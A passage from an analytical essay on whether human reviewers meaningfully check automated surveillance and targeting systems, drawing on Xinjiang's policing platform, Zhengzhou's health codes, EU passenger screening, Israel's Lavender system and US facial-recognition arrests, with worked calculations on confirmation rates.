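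The strongest reason for keeping a human reviewer is that she might one day refuse, or tell someone what she has seen. How often she confirms the software's decisions on ordinary days doesn't measure this possibility. A government that wants to detain thousands of people for their opinions needs the cooperation of everyone whose signature the process requires, and replacing those signatories with software removes people who might have objected.

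There is some evidence that people in such jobs do object. Intelligence officers who had worked with Lavender, an Israeli system, revealed to +972 Magazine how hastily some analysts approved its targets, but too late for the people it had already marked. In 2014, 43 veterans and reservists of Unit 8200 signed a public letter refusing to take part in its operations against Palestinians. They refused the work as a whole rather than rejecting particular flags, and about a decade later the unit was training a language model on intercepted conversations.

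A case from outside surveillance shows how a careful reviewer can catch an automated error. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance after failing an automated background check. The legal scholar Aziz Huq recounts the case from a book by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. The mistake came to light because, in O'Neil's words, "one conscientious human being" looked into the result. If that person had merely confirmed it, Taylor would have been no better off than with no reviewer.

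These examples show that refusal and disclosure are possible, but not how often either happens. Agencies can make both rarer by choosing compliant staff and showing each of them only a small part of the operation. An analyst who sees only a sentence, a translation and a score may not know that she is helping to build a list of dissidents, and so may find nothing to refuse or disclose.

Critics also reply that thin review can displace stronger controls. Crootof and colleagues report that, after a class action over automated fraud accusations by Michigan's unemployment agency, the state committed to having a human involved in every finding of fraud. This was probably an improvement, since the accusations that a human had reviewed were wrong about half as often as the rest. But the system had also sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often didn't check, then begun taking money from their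 wages and tax refunds when they didn't answer. Adding a reviewer at the end of the process doesn't by itself ensure that people hear about the accusations against them.

Getting rid of the reviewer might not bring in anything better, since an agency might simply save her salary. It is more sensible to keep her but hold the tool to the same legal rules as one without a human reviewer. Her review would still slow the agency down, and she might still object, but the agency could no longer use her presence to escape testing, notice or outside approval.

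### Might a tested machine protect people better?

All these defences assume that it is worth having a person involved in the decision. Huq (2020) disputes this in *A Right to a Human Decision*. He examines the right granted by Article 22 of the GDPR and concludes that nothing justifies it as a general right. He notes that the GDPR does not cover criminal and security investigations, but his argument applies to them as much as to welfare or hiring.

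Huq begins by pointing out that no decision is purely a machine's, because people choose the type of model and its training data. Every system would therefore already satisfy a right to some human involvement. To mean anything, the right has to be to human judgment after the machine has classified a particular person. Huq then asks what a human reviewer adds at that point.

A human reviewer may not make decisions more accurate. Huq argues that, on tasks both can do, machines often wrongly flag fewer people than humans do and also miss fewer people they should flag. He cites Berk, Sorenson and Barnes, who studied hearings for people accused of domestic violence. They estimated that having a machine instead of judges decide whom to release could cut the proportion of released defendants who reoffend from 20 to 10 percent. Huq accepts that others doubt whether anyone can predict violence by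 individuals. He also describes Flint, Michigan, which had a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave in to community pressure, went back to relying on human judgment, and found far fewer of them.

A person isn't necessarily easier to understand than a machine, either. Huq argues that other people's minds are black boxes too, and that there are ways to test a machine. An investigator can change one detail of the input and see whether the result changes. In the invented case, she could replace "bury" with "beat" in the football fan's message and run the model again. She can't repeat the test on the analyst, who would remember the original message. She can ask why the analyst confirmed the flag, but the analyst may not know or may not say.

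Huq sees some value in human involvement. He calls the right to a human decision an "enervating friction on state action", and thinks keeping people involved in drone strikes could be justified if it led to fewer strikes without seriously harming the war effort. But he would rather deal with excessive trust in machines through frequent audits than rely on individuals to assert a right. He also thinks it would take "heroic assumptions" to believe that scattered individuals could use such a right to correct an imbalance of power between themselves and the state.

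Huq's alternative is a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the machine must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards of performance. He admits that more work is needed to say when a machine satisfies due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* interprets his proposal as a call for better decisions, whether from humans or machines.

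Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, criticise arguments that start from how badly people make decisions. They reply that deciding about human beings involves special emotional and moral considerations. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees with Huq that the right to a human decision has failed, whether its purpose is accuracy or dignity, but draws a different lesson. He wants the law to foster human agency by other means, because a human in the loop can't do so alone.

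Huq says that a machine is the wrong tool when there is too little historical data, when nobody can define or measure what it should predict, or when the decision has an ethical component. Matching a face to a photograph meets the first two conditions for using a machine, because there are plenty of photographs and an officer can usually find out whether the match was right. Predicting who will become a terrorist meets them far less well, because attacks are rare and being on a suspicion list doesn't prove that someone is dangerous. A model trained on past entries would reproduce analysts' suspicions, including the mistaken ones. Huq's argument for machine decisions therefore supports using a well-tested machine to establish who someone is much more strongly than using one to decide whether he is a threat.

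Testing could still help the analyst. In the invented case, eight of the 200 flagged messages are dangerous, so a flag is right 4 percent of the time. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the predicted thing turns out to be true, so calibrated scores for these messages would average 4 percent. She would probably find a 4 percent chance that the sender was planning violence easier to reject than a red label saying "high threat".

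But a court-enforced right to a well-calibrated machine has the same weakness as the right that Huq rejects. The football fan doesn't know that a model scored his message, so he can't ask a court to examine the model or demand a careful analyst. An inspector with access to the model, its flags and records of what later happened to the people it flagged could examine the model without waiting for a complaint.

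## The case that repressive states do not depend on sign-off

Sceptics doubt that a reviewer's signature matters, though critics and defenders of human review agree that it does. A government with enough police, informants and cells, and no independent court, can detain people without a signature, so it has little use for a reviewer who makes its conduct look lawful. Sceptics also doubt that the people in these systems are there for show, since many of them work long hours finding people to detain.

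Most of the evidence comes from China, where leaked files and a leaked police app have revealed what officials did with flags.

### Sixteen million informants

The political scientist Minxin Pei (2023), in *The Sentinel State*, describes Chinese surveillance as above all labour-intensive, with technology as a supplement. The official security forces are small for a country of 1.4 billion people. According to Pei's figures, reported in The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024), China has about two million uniformed police and probably about 100,000 agents in the domestic security service. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, employed 91,000 full-time officers, or 0.6 percent of the population. At that ratio, China would have 8.4 million such officers.

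Ordinary citizens do much of the remaining surveillance. Pei estimates that China has 16 million citizen informants, more than one in every hundred people (WBUR, 2024). China's domestic security spending grew 24-fold between 1991 and 2020, but it paid for both cameras and people, so the increase doesn't show which matters more.

Pei's better argument, in China Leadership Monitor, is that surveillance technology has many blind spots. The police keep track of "Key Individuals", a category that includes people who repeatedly petition the government, members of banned religious groups, former soldiers and ethnic minorities. When cameras lose sight of them, local officials and informants have to find them in person.

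Pei writes about how the Communist Party keeps power, and his thesis bears on human review only indirectly. If people raise many of the suspicions and do most of the checking, the party did not add them to make an automated system look legitimate. But the more people a state needs, the more there are who might refuse, as defenders of human review hope they will. The protection this offers depends on what happens to an official who decides that a suspect has done nothing wrong.

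### What the Xinjiang platform sent to officials

Xinjiang, in north-western China, is the best case to examine. The authorities there have detained Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims en masse since late 2016. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) cites credible estimates of up to a million people in "political education" camps. Police in the region use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data about residents from checkpoints, cameras, phones, petrol stations and home visits, and flags people for officials to investigate.

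Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the mobile app that connects officials to the platform and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it. Without a password, the researchers could learn what the app required of officials but not how the central system selected people. Cure53's *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App "IJOP"* (2018) grades each finding by how certain it is. For example, the company considered it proven that the app received data on electricity consumption from headquarters, but only assumed that it was building a map of wireless networks.

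The platform flagged people for using more electricity than normal, driving a car registered to someone else, staying abroad "too long", having a phone that dropped off the network, or having a relative who had got a new phone number. Officials had to check phones for 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp, Telegram and many services that hide a user's online activity. Other grounds for suspicion included collecting money for a mosque "with enthusiasm" and seldom using one's front door.

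Much of this required no artificial intelligence. Human Rights Watch found that the platform appeared to work largely through simple rules, such as investigating anyone who drives a car registered to someone else. But James Mulvenon, an expert on Chinese government documents, described it to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) as a "cybernetic brain" that substitutes artificial intelligence for human judgment. The app's code fits Human Rights Watch's description, although the central system may have been more sophisticated.

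After flagging someone, the platform sent an official an "investigative mission" with the person's details and the reason for suspicion. The official questioned the person or the family, often looked through a phone, and filled in a feedback form. For unusual electricity use, the official could choose from a list of explanations: new household appliances, renovation, farming, tools with no reasonable domestic use, or no explanation at all. The official then recorded whether the police should investigate in depth, and the answers went back to the central system.

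The official left his desk, met the person and gathered evidence that did not come from the machine, which is far more work than the invented analyst does when she presses "confirm". Since 2014 the Xinjiang authorities have sent 200,000 officials and employees of state bodies on regular home visits, and one official lamented that colleagues had worked so hard to meet the platform's requirements that their eyes were red.

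This checking could correct factual mistakes. A farmer's electric pump, for example, might explain his meter reading. But if the platform flagged a man for having WhatsApp, even a diligent official would only confirm that he had it. The problem was the rule that made the app suspicious. Human Rights Watch points out that using WhatsApp was not a crime under Chinese law, and that no law defined how long was "too long" to stay abroad.

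Phone searches in Urumqi, the regional capital, had the same defect. Police there compared files on residents' phones with a master list of content they considered suspicious. Human Rights Watch's *China Phone Search Program Tramples Uyghur Rights* (2023) examined more than 1,000 different matching files from the phones of about 1,400 people. About 57 percent of the files appeared to be common religious material, such as readings of the Quran. A second official checking each match would have confirmed that the files were the same.

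### One week in June 2017

A leaked government bulletin gives the results of a single week. ICIJ published it in 2019 with other secret documents as the China Cables, after linguists and experts had examined them. The Chinese government calls the documents a fabrication. According to ICIJ's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2019), the platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons" in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang between 19 and 25 June 2017. Officials reported these outcomes:

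| Outcome | People | Share of flags |
|---|---|---|
| "Education and training", meaning the camps | 15,683 | 64% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
| Preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminal detention | 706 | 3% |
| No outcome given | 419 | 2% |

There is no line for people whom officials cleared. Some may be among the 419, but the 419 could just as well be an error, because the flags listed for the four prefectures add up to 200 more than the stated total. Of the 18,485 people with one of the other three outcomes, 89 percent went to a camp or into criminal detention. Most of the reasons for failing to detain the rest were unrelated to innocence. Some people had moved away, used someone else's documents, or died.

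These figures look like a very high confirmation rate, but the rate varied a lot between prefectures. Officials sent 92 percent of flagged people in Hotan to a camp or into criminal detention, compared with 32 percent in Kezhou. An error of 200 in either prefecture's count of flags would not come close to closing that gap. The platform may have flagged more serious cases in Hotan, or Kezhou's officials may have been more willing to leave people at home. The second explanation would mean that human judgment decided whether thousands of people went to a camp, but the bulletin doesn't give enough detail to tell which is right.

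Senior officials wanted more checking, too. Zhu Hailun, then Xinjiang's top security official, added a handwritten note to the bulletin telling the prefectures to "increase the intensity of examinations" and report back. The bulletin also instructed officials to enter people they found unreliable into the platform so that it could track them. Later flags could therefore rest on an earlier official's suspicions.

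### What it took to clear someone

In theory, officials could clear people whom the platform had flagged. The feedback form included innocent explanations, and Bulletin No. 14 set out what should happen to flagged public officials and students if the check found no problem. The public officials were to clear the matter up with their employer and write a guarantee, and the students were to receive "criticism and education guidance". The bulletin gave no such instructions for anyone else.

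For other people the default was detention. ICIJ's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 20* (2019) concerns Zapya, a popular file-sharing app that the authorities believed people were using to spread violent recordings. The platform counted almost 1.9 million Uyghur users and identified 40,557 with "many harmful tags". These users also belonged to a suspect group, such as unauthorised imams and their associates, or people with relatives who had stayed abroad. Local officials had three days to investigate them one by one and report back, or about 13,500 people a day. Anyone they could not clear of suspicion "at the moment" was to go into "concentrated training" while the screening continued.

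That instruction matters more than the deadline. An official with three weeks for each case would still have had to prove that a Zapya user was not a terrorist, and hardly anyone can prove that about a neighbour. More time and better information, two of the conditions for meaningful review, help little when the reviewer must detain people in case of doubt.

Even good evidence could fail to prevent detention. A woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Inzhu lived outside China, and her husband travelled regularly to Xinjiang. Officials there found WhatsApp on his phone. He explained that new phones in the country where he lived came with it installed. The officials asked for a receipt, and Inzhu sent one. Shortly afterwards the authorities took him to a camp.

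The Intercept (2021) obtained a database of police reports from Urumqi, and The New Arab's *Chinese police database details extensive monitoring of Uighur Muslims' activities* recounts one case from it. Officers investigating a chat group came across a man with no connection to it and noted that he "has good behaviour and we do not have any suspicion". They still decided to "control and monitor" him because of his eldest sister's religious activities.

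Officials had reason to be afraid. The app scored their performance, logged their location when they submitted information, and let supervisors watch their progress. Human Rights Watch found that failing to meet the campaign's requirements could be dangerous, especially for officials from ethnic minorities, because the campaign also detained officials it considered disloyal. An official in Xinjiang could lose his freedom, while the invented analyst risks her job. Nobody outside the government knows how often anyone was punished for clearing a particular person.

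The authorities also didn't always get approval from the proper body. The Strategist reports that they caught Anayit Abliz, then 18, using a file-sharing app in 2017 and sent him to a camp. His neighbourhood committee, nominally a voluntary body that provides local services, later "sentenced" him to three years in prison. While he was in detention, committee officials visited his family six times in one week to check whether they were emotionally stable.

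This evidence supports the sceptics. Xinjiang had plenty of human review, some of it laborious, but it mostly served to carry out detentions that senior officials wanted. However, the evidence comes from the most intense phase of one campaign in one region, so it does not show that Chinese officials always have so little room to say no.

### The red codes in Zhengzhou

In Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, people introduced errors into an automated system, whereas human review assumes that people correct the machine's errors. During the pandemic, China's health code app gave each user a colour, and a red code barred people from public transport and could put them in quarantine. In 2022 several small rural banks in Henan froze withdrawals, and depositors began travelling to the province to protest. Their codes turned red, although they had followed the epidemic rules. Shine's *Red card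 for officials over Henan red code drama* reports that some arrived with a green code, which turned red after the authorities identified them as aggrieved depositors.

City investigators counted 1,317 depositors with altered health codes, according to the state-run Global Times' *5 officials in C China's Henan punished for abusing the health code*. Of these, 446 had scanned a code at a venue in Zhengzhou. The other 871 were outside the city and had scanned a Zhengzhou venue code that someone sent them.

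China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* reports that Feng Xianbin and his deputy, Zhang Linlin, made the decision. Feng ran the social governance department of the city's epidemic control centre and was also a senior official in the Communist Party committee that oversees the city's police and courts. Three others carried out their instructions. The authorities punished all five, including an executive at a data company, according to Caixin's *Local Officials Punished for Abusing China's Health Code System* (2022). Feng lost his party post. Global Times reports that Zhang received a warning, but Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* reports a demotion.

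If these officials had left the software alone, the codes would presumably have stayed green. Requiring a human to approve every red code would not have helped, because the people with the authority to approve them wanted them red. The city needed an independent reviewer outside Feng's chain of command, but a government that tolerates independent reviewers is less likely to have this problem.

The punishments did not end the practice. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reports that more depositors' codes turned red in early July, and that many depositors said their codes went green as soon as they called a city hotline. The authorities also used force. Thornton describes a protest by several thousand depositors outside the Zhengzhou branch of China's central bank, where local police and a crowd of men in white shirts beat many of them and put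 dozens in hospital.

### "The camera recognised you"

Police officers in Moscow have used facial recognition to justify their actions. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who was facing up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. The police found pictures of Glukhin's protest on Telegram, and a week later officers stopped him in the underground. According to Glukhin, they told him that the facial recognition cameras had identified him. A Russian court fined him for failing to notify the authorities of a solo demonstration.

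In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to free expression and private life. The judges accepted that the police had used facial recognition, partly because nothing else explained how they had found him so quickly. Russian law didn't require officers to record their use of the technology, so Glukhin could hardly have used documents to prove it.

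Reuters reported in March 2023, after reviewing more than 2,000 court cases, that cameras had helped the police arrest hundreds of protesters like Glukhin. After Russia invaded Ukraine, officers also used the cameras to detain people before protests began.

An officer who stops someone on the underground may check the match carefully, as officers in London do. Checking could not help Glukhin, because the match was correct and his offence was the protest itself. Critics also expect an agency to point to a human to make a machine's decision acceptable, but the officers in his case pointed to a machine to explain what they were doing.

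Human Rights Watch makes a similar accusation about Xinjiang. Its researcher Maya Wang calls predictive policing a "pseudo-scientific fig leaf" for the repression of Turkic Muslims, in a statement on the website of IFEX, a network of free-expression groups. According to the statement, officials alone decide whom to detain, without lawyers or a trial. If she is right, the software makes decisions that officials have made for political reasons look scientific, and a human signature does not make them look more so.

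### Language models and the need for people

Pei's argument may weaken as software takes over more of the reading. In 2019 Human Rights Watch wondered how long Xinjiang could sustain so many investigations by hand. *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* (TechCrunch, March 2025) describes a database of 133,000 examples for a language model that flags politically sensitive posts. One example is a complaint about police officers extorting money from business owners. The database shows that somebody was building such a system, but not whether people read the flagged posts or what they could do about a wrong flag.

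A model like this could replace censors and informants who read what others write, but it can't visit a family six times in a week. The state would need fewer people to decide who looks suspicious, but would still need people to make the arrests. The people making arrests would know less about the reasons for them, and so would have less reason to refuse.

### Why bother with secret procedures?

Critics of nominal review have a good reply to the sceptics. Repressive states produce a lot of procedure, which would be odd if it meant nothing to them. In November 2017 Zhu approved a manual for running the camps, which ICIJ (2019) published in translation as part of the China Cables. It requires video surveillance without blind spots, double locks on dormitory doors, regular earthquake checks, fire precautions, food safety tests in large camps, and a weekly phone call between each detainee and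 their family.

The manual was secret, so it can't have been meant to reassure the public or foreign governments. It calls detainees "students" who "graduate", even though its readers ran the camps and knew about the locks. This is some evidence that the officials themselves were an audience for legitimation, since euphemisms can make unpleasant work easier to do. The wording may also just be how Chinese officials write.

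The rules did little to protect detainees. Former detainees told journalists and foreign officials about torture and deaths, and their testimony suggests that staff widely ignored the rule about phone calls. But procedure can control officials without protecting anyone else. A government that depends on hundreds of thousands of people to carry out its orders needs to know whether they did, and the app's feedback forms and scores provided that information. In such a system, an official's signature serves mostly as evidence to his superiors that he has obeyed.

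Zhengzhou fits this explanation. According to Sixth Tone, the investigators found that Feng and Zhang had given out red codes "without authorization". Global Times reports that the investigators' official statement accused the two of damaging the "seriousness" of the health code rules. The party punished subordinates for misusing one of its instruments, while legal experts told Sixth Tone that liability for invading the depositors' privacy remained unresolved.

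The authorities also wanted some cases to look proper in court. They followed criminal procedure when they wanted a conviction and otherwise did without it. Bulletin No. 14 told the police to preserve evidence and assemble it into a chain for prosecutors and judges. In 2018 a court in southern Xinjiang sentenced a Uyghur man to ten years for acts such as urging his co-workers to pray and to avoid pornography. He had a lawyer, who asked for leniency, and the prosecution had witnesses. But in the week the bulletin covers, officials sent 22 people to a camp for every one they detained as a criminal suspect.

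The Chinese government produced a different kind of paperwork in response to foreign criticism. It tried to keep the camps secret until satellite images and witnesses made that impossible. In October 2018 Xinjiang's governor acknowledged the camps but called them vocational training institutions, and an official white paper the following August credited them with ending terrorist attacks. When the Guardian asked about the China Cables, the Chinese embassy in London referred to seven white papers and described courses in Mandarin and job skills.

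The government wrote white papers, so it did care to some degree how its conduct looked abroad. But Human Rights Watch reports that the authorities boasted that their "sophisticated" systems targeted terrorists "with precision". The embassy did not claim in its statement that a trained officer had reviewed each flag. A promise of careful human review would have done little to answer foreign critics anyway, since they objected to the camps themselves.

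## Do reviewers change the outcome?

Suppose the agency in the invented case expands its programme, and its model now scans one message from each of 1,000,000 people, 100 of whom are planning violence. The model correctly flags 90 percent of those 100 and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. This produces 90 correct flags and 9,999 wrong ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

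Two reviewers each go through all 10,089 flags. One is bored and rejects 10 percent of them at random. The other is careful and rejects 90 percent of the wrong flags, but also 10 percent of the correct ones.

| | Correct flags kept | Wrong flags kept | Names on the list | Share of the list that is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 | 0.9% |
| Bored reviewer | 81 | about 8,999 | about 9,080 | 0.9% |
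| Careful reviewer | 81 | about 1,000 | about 1,081 | 7.5% |

The bored reviewer has overruled the software about 1,000 times, and her agency could truthfully tell a legislature so, but her list is no more accurate than the machine's. The careful reviewer spares about 9,000 innocent people and misses nine real threats, the same number as the bored reviewer. The careful reviewer's list still contains twelve innocent people for every dangerous one.

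At 20 seconds per flag, reviewing all the flags takes about 56 hours, or seven eight-hour shifts. At ten minutes per flag, it takes about 1,680 hours, or 210 shifts. An agency that budgets for seven shifts can't expect careful review.

### What a confirmation rate leaves out

A high confirmation rate does not prove rubber-stamping, because the rate also depends on how many of the flags are correct. The bored reviewer confirms 90 percent of the flags and the careful one 11 percent, but these rates are comparable only because both reviewed the same flags. If every flag were correct, the careful reviewer would still reject a tenth of them, so she would confirm 90 percent, the same as the bored reviewer.

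This happens because the rate depends on the share of flags that are correct (*p*), the share of correct flags the reviewer confirms (*s*), and the share of wrong flags she confirms (*f*).

confirmation rate = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

The confirmation rate alone, whether high or low, isn't enough to work out the other three numbers. A reviewer who rejects nine flags in ten at random has a confirmation rate of 10 percent. She looks stricter than the careful reviewer, but the flags she confirms are wrong about as often as the machine's.

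Wagner considers it a sign of quasi-automation if a reviewer very rarely disagrees with the machine. This is useful, but it would miss the bored reviewer, who disagreed a thousand times. The same caution applies to the acceptance rate for nominations to the American watchlist.

A confirmation rate is more informative when another source shows the most flags that could be right. If real threats are so rare that at most 1 percent of flags can be correct, an agency that confirms 95 percent of all flags must be confirming nearly all the wrong ones.

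Otherwise, the agency has to plant flags whose correct answers it already knows. Of 100 planted wrong flags, the careful reviewer would confirm about ten and the bored one about 90. Planted correct flags would measure *s* in the same way. The agency could then rearrange the formula to estimate how good the machine is:

*p* = (confirmation rate − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

For the careful reviewer this gives 0.9 percent, which is correct. The bored reviewer's decisions don't depend on what the messages contain, so her *s* and *f* are equal and the formula can't give an estimate without dividing by zero. When threats are rare, small errors in the test can also ruin the estimate. If the test put the careful reviewer's *f* at 11 percent instead of 10, the formula would give a negative share of correct flags. So although planting flags is a good way to test a reviewer, it is a poor way to test a machine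 that looks for rare threats.

The evidence about the four systems below comes from official statistics, anonymous testimony, police records and training manuals rather than from such a test. These sources differ a lot in how much they can prove.

### Passenger screening in Europe

Airlines send booking data for flights into and out of the European Union to a Passenger Information Unit in each member state. The unit's software compares the data with databases of wanted people and objects. It also searches for patterns that investigators associate with crime, such as a last-minute ticket bought with cash for a route that drug smugglers often use. EU law requires the unit's staff to review every match individually before passing it to the police, customs or another authority.

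The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020) reports that, across the whole system in 2019, the software flagged 0.59 percent of passengers and reviewers passed on 0.11 percent. For every million passengers, the software flagged 5,900 and reviewers discarded about 4,800 of those.

Newer figures come from Germany, where the government regularly answers parliamentary questions. The latest answer is in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026), and the previous year's figures are in its *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025). Germany counts cases, and one case can combine several matches for one passenger on one flight.

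| | Flagged by software | Passed on after review | Share of flags passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2018 | 0.25% of passengers | 0.04% of passengers | about 16% |
| EU, 2019 | 0.59% of passengers | 0.11% of passengers | about 19% |
| Germany, 2024 | 214,240 cases | 89,982 cases | 42% |
| Germany, 2025 | 247,042 cases | 100,406 cases | 41% |

Reviewers here do change outcomes. In 2025 the German unit discarded more than 146,000 cases that would otherwise have gone to the police or customs. This is hard to reconcile with the critics' strongest claim, that the reviewer approves whatever the machine produces. It also qualifies Wagner's account of passenger screening. He thought a police officer at the border would hardly ever ignore a lead. That may be true, but in the EU another official has already discarded many leads before the officer sees them.

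The German unit also appears to have enough time. If all 100 staff did nothing but review flags for 220 days a year, each would handle about 11 cases a day, at about 43 minutes per case. The actual time per case must be lower, because the unit has other work, including more than 7,000 requests to search old records in 2025. But even a quarter of that time would be far more than the invented analyst gets. Airlines also send the data one to two days before departure, so nobody has to decide while a passenger waits at a desk.

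Much of the reviewers' work is probably fairly simple. The European Commission says the review is meant to remove false matches, such as when a passenger shares a name with a wanted person. Such mix-ups are to be expected because booking data are unverified and supplied by the passengers themselves. A reviewer can often resolve a match by comparing other details, such as those from the passenger's travel document, without having to judge whether anyone is dangerous.

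Patterns are a harder test because they may flag people the police have never heard of. Only 4,615 of the German cases in 2025, or 2 percent, came from patterns, and the government did not publish a separate confirmation rate for them. The rate for database matches would be between 39.5 and 41.4 percent, however many pattern cases reviewers confirmed. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the overall rate about how well reviewers handle predictions, the flags most like the invented analyst's.

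It is also unclear how often the reviewers were right. The Deutscher Bundestag figures for 2025 record 12,819 measures in which officers found the passenger and confirmed that they were the person named in an alert. These include 5,408 targeted checks and 458 refusals of entry. Another 1,556 were based on alerts for arrest, and the federal police made 982 arrests on entry. Many of the confirmed flags therefore identified the right person. But the figures don't show how many were mistakes, because some passengers book a flight and never board it, and the government has no analysis of what followed 76,204 referrals about wanted objects. The figures also don't show how many wanted people the reviewers wrongly discarded.

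Reviewers may not find out which of their confirmations were wrong, and without that feedback they have little chance to improve. According to the Commission, their units in some member states complained that the police told them little about what happened after a referral. The police cited confidentiality, data protection and unfinished investigations. One country's authorities argued that they had no legal basis for telling the unit how individual cases turned out.

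The Commission nevertheless cites the low share of passengers passed on as evidence that the system is "targeted" and limits interference with privacy. This is fair for the second stage, since fewer people face questions at the airport. But reviewers must read about a passenger before they can discard a flag. The Commission says that a false match intrudes on people's rights more than storing their data does, because the unit's staff never see data that are only stored.

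### Lavender and the twenty-second check

The best-known claim about nominal review concerns Lavender, the Israeli system that produced lists of suspected militants in Gaza. According to Fortune (2024), Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. People with high scores became potential targets for assassination. At one point the list reportedly contained as many as 37,000 names.

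Longreads (2024) quotes a +972 Magazine report in which an intelligence source said that he and his colleagues often served only as a "rubber stamp". He said they would spend about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. According to the same report, early in the war the army did not require officers to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence.

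Checking a target's sex could not have caught the most important mistake, which is flagging a male civilian, such as a teacher or taxi driver, as a militant. If militants are men, the check removes women flagged by error, but an officer could perform it perfectly and still approve every civilian man on the list.

Fortune also reports that the army knew the system was only 90 percent accurate in identifying militants. If that means 90 percent of the names were correct, a list of 37,000 would include 3,700 people who were not militants. A perfect reviewer would remove those 3,700 and keep 33,300. A reviewer who rejected every tenth name at random would also keep 33,300, but about 3,330 of them would be wrong. Both reviewers would confirm 90 percent of the names, so even with an official record of thousands of rejections, we could not tell whether the army's reviewers had protected anyone.

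At 20 seconds per name, one officer could review the whole list in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At ten minutes per name, it would take almost 6,200 hours. The Conversation cites an earlier Middle East Eye report in which an Israeli intelligence source said that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". A large enough staff could have done it, but the bombing would have been slower.

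The army denies the central claim. In a statement quoted in The Washington Times (2024), it says it uses no AI that "identifies terrorist operatives" or predicts who might be one. It calls its information systems "merely tools for analysts" and says analysts must independently verify that each target is acceptable under international law and the army's own restrictions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that the army also rejects "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people.

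Both sides could be partly right, since an order to examine every target independently sets out what officers were supposed to do, while the sources described what they said they did. The dispute over whether Lavender "identifies" militants may also be partly about wording. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the army describes a tool for managing intelligence that only produces correlations. An officer who treats a high score as sufficient can still use a ranked list of correlations as a list of suspects.

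The Jerusalem Post reports that an Israeli intelligence official described a longer procedure to the Washington Post, in which an analyst vets the recommendations and a senior officer then puts those that pass in a "target bank". NZ Herald reports the army's claim that its tools have reduced harm to civilians and made a "human-led process" more accurate. But the procedure the official described applies to algorithms that locate tunnels, rockets and other military targets. An analyst can look for a rocket launcher in a satellite image but can't check a person's membership of an armed group in the same way, so this account doesn't answer the allegation about Lavender.

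The evidence for the 20-second check is anonymous testimony, and Fortune notes that it could not verify the accounts. The sources are worth taking seriously because they served in the war and described their own work, but one officer's account of spending 20 seconds doesn't establish the average for the whole army. The army has time stamps or could produce them, and it could publish how many names its analysts rejected and why.

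Giving officers more time might not have been enough. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. If the data behind a score are wrong, an officer who spends an hour rereading them will repeat the machine's mistake. IEMed (2025), a yearbook on the Mediterranean region, lists among the concerns about these systems a lack of post-operation assessments that could have improved their use. Without them, an officer who approved a wrong target would probably never learn of the mistake.

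RUSI suggests that such hurried checks are likely due to automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and tired analysts. More time would help with fatigue, but an officer under pressure to produce targets might use the extra time to approve more of them.

### Arrests after a face match

American detectives who use facial recognition upload a picture of an unknown suspect, and the software returns similar faces from a database. They can usually investigate for days or weeks before arresting anyone. Police policies commonly treat a match as a lead that needs supporting evidence.

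In January 2025 the Washington Post published an investigation of 23 police departments that had detailed records of their use of facial recognition. Fifteen of them, in 12 states, had arrested people identified by the software without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases contrary to their own rules. The Post counted at least eight wrongful arrests across the country and concluded that the police could probably have ruled out most of these people with basic checks, such as checking an alibi or comparing tattoos. One of the eight, Christopher Gatlin of St. Louis, spent more than 16 months in jail.

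These numbers do not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches the police ran, how many matches detectives rejected, or how many innocent people pleaded guilty or never found out that software had picked them out. A department with good records may also behave differently from one that keeps none. But the investigation shows that detectives often obtained no corroboration, even when a rule required it and they had time to look for it.

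Some evidence that seems to confirm a match isn't independent of it. After getting a match, a detective may put the person's photograph in a line-up and ask a witness to choose. The software has searched a huge database for someone who resembles the culprit, so the witness is likely to see a resemblance too. If she picks that photograph, she may only be confirming that the person looks like the culprit, which is the same fact the match rests on.

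The New York Times reported in August 2025 that New York police had arrested Trevis Williams for indecent exposure earlier that year, after facial recognition produced his photograph and the victim picked him out of a line-up. He was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and his phone's location data indicated that he had been miles away. He spent more than two days in jail, and prosecutors later dropped the case. The police department replied that it never makes an arrest on facial recognition alone, which was literally true in his case because it also had the line-up identification.

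Detroit has closed this gap in its written rules. In a 2024 settlement with the man whose arrest its police chief had blamed on a sloppy investigation, the city agreed that officers may not arrest someone solely because of a match, or because of a line-up that directly follows from one. Officers need independent and reliable evidence before they hold the line-up. This rule is better than one that only requires a human to confirm the match, because it specifies what the human has to find.

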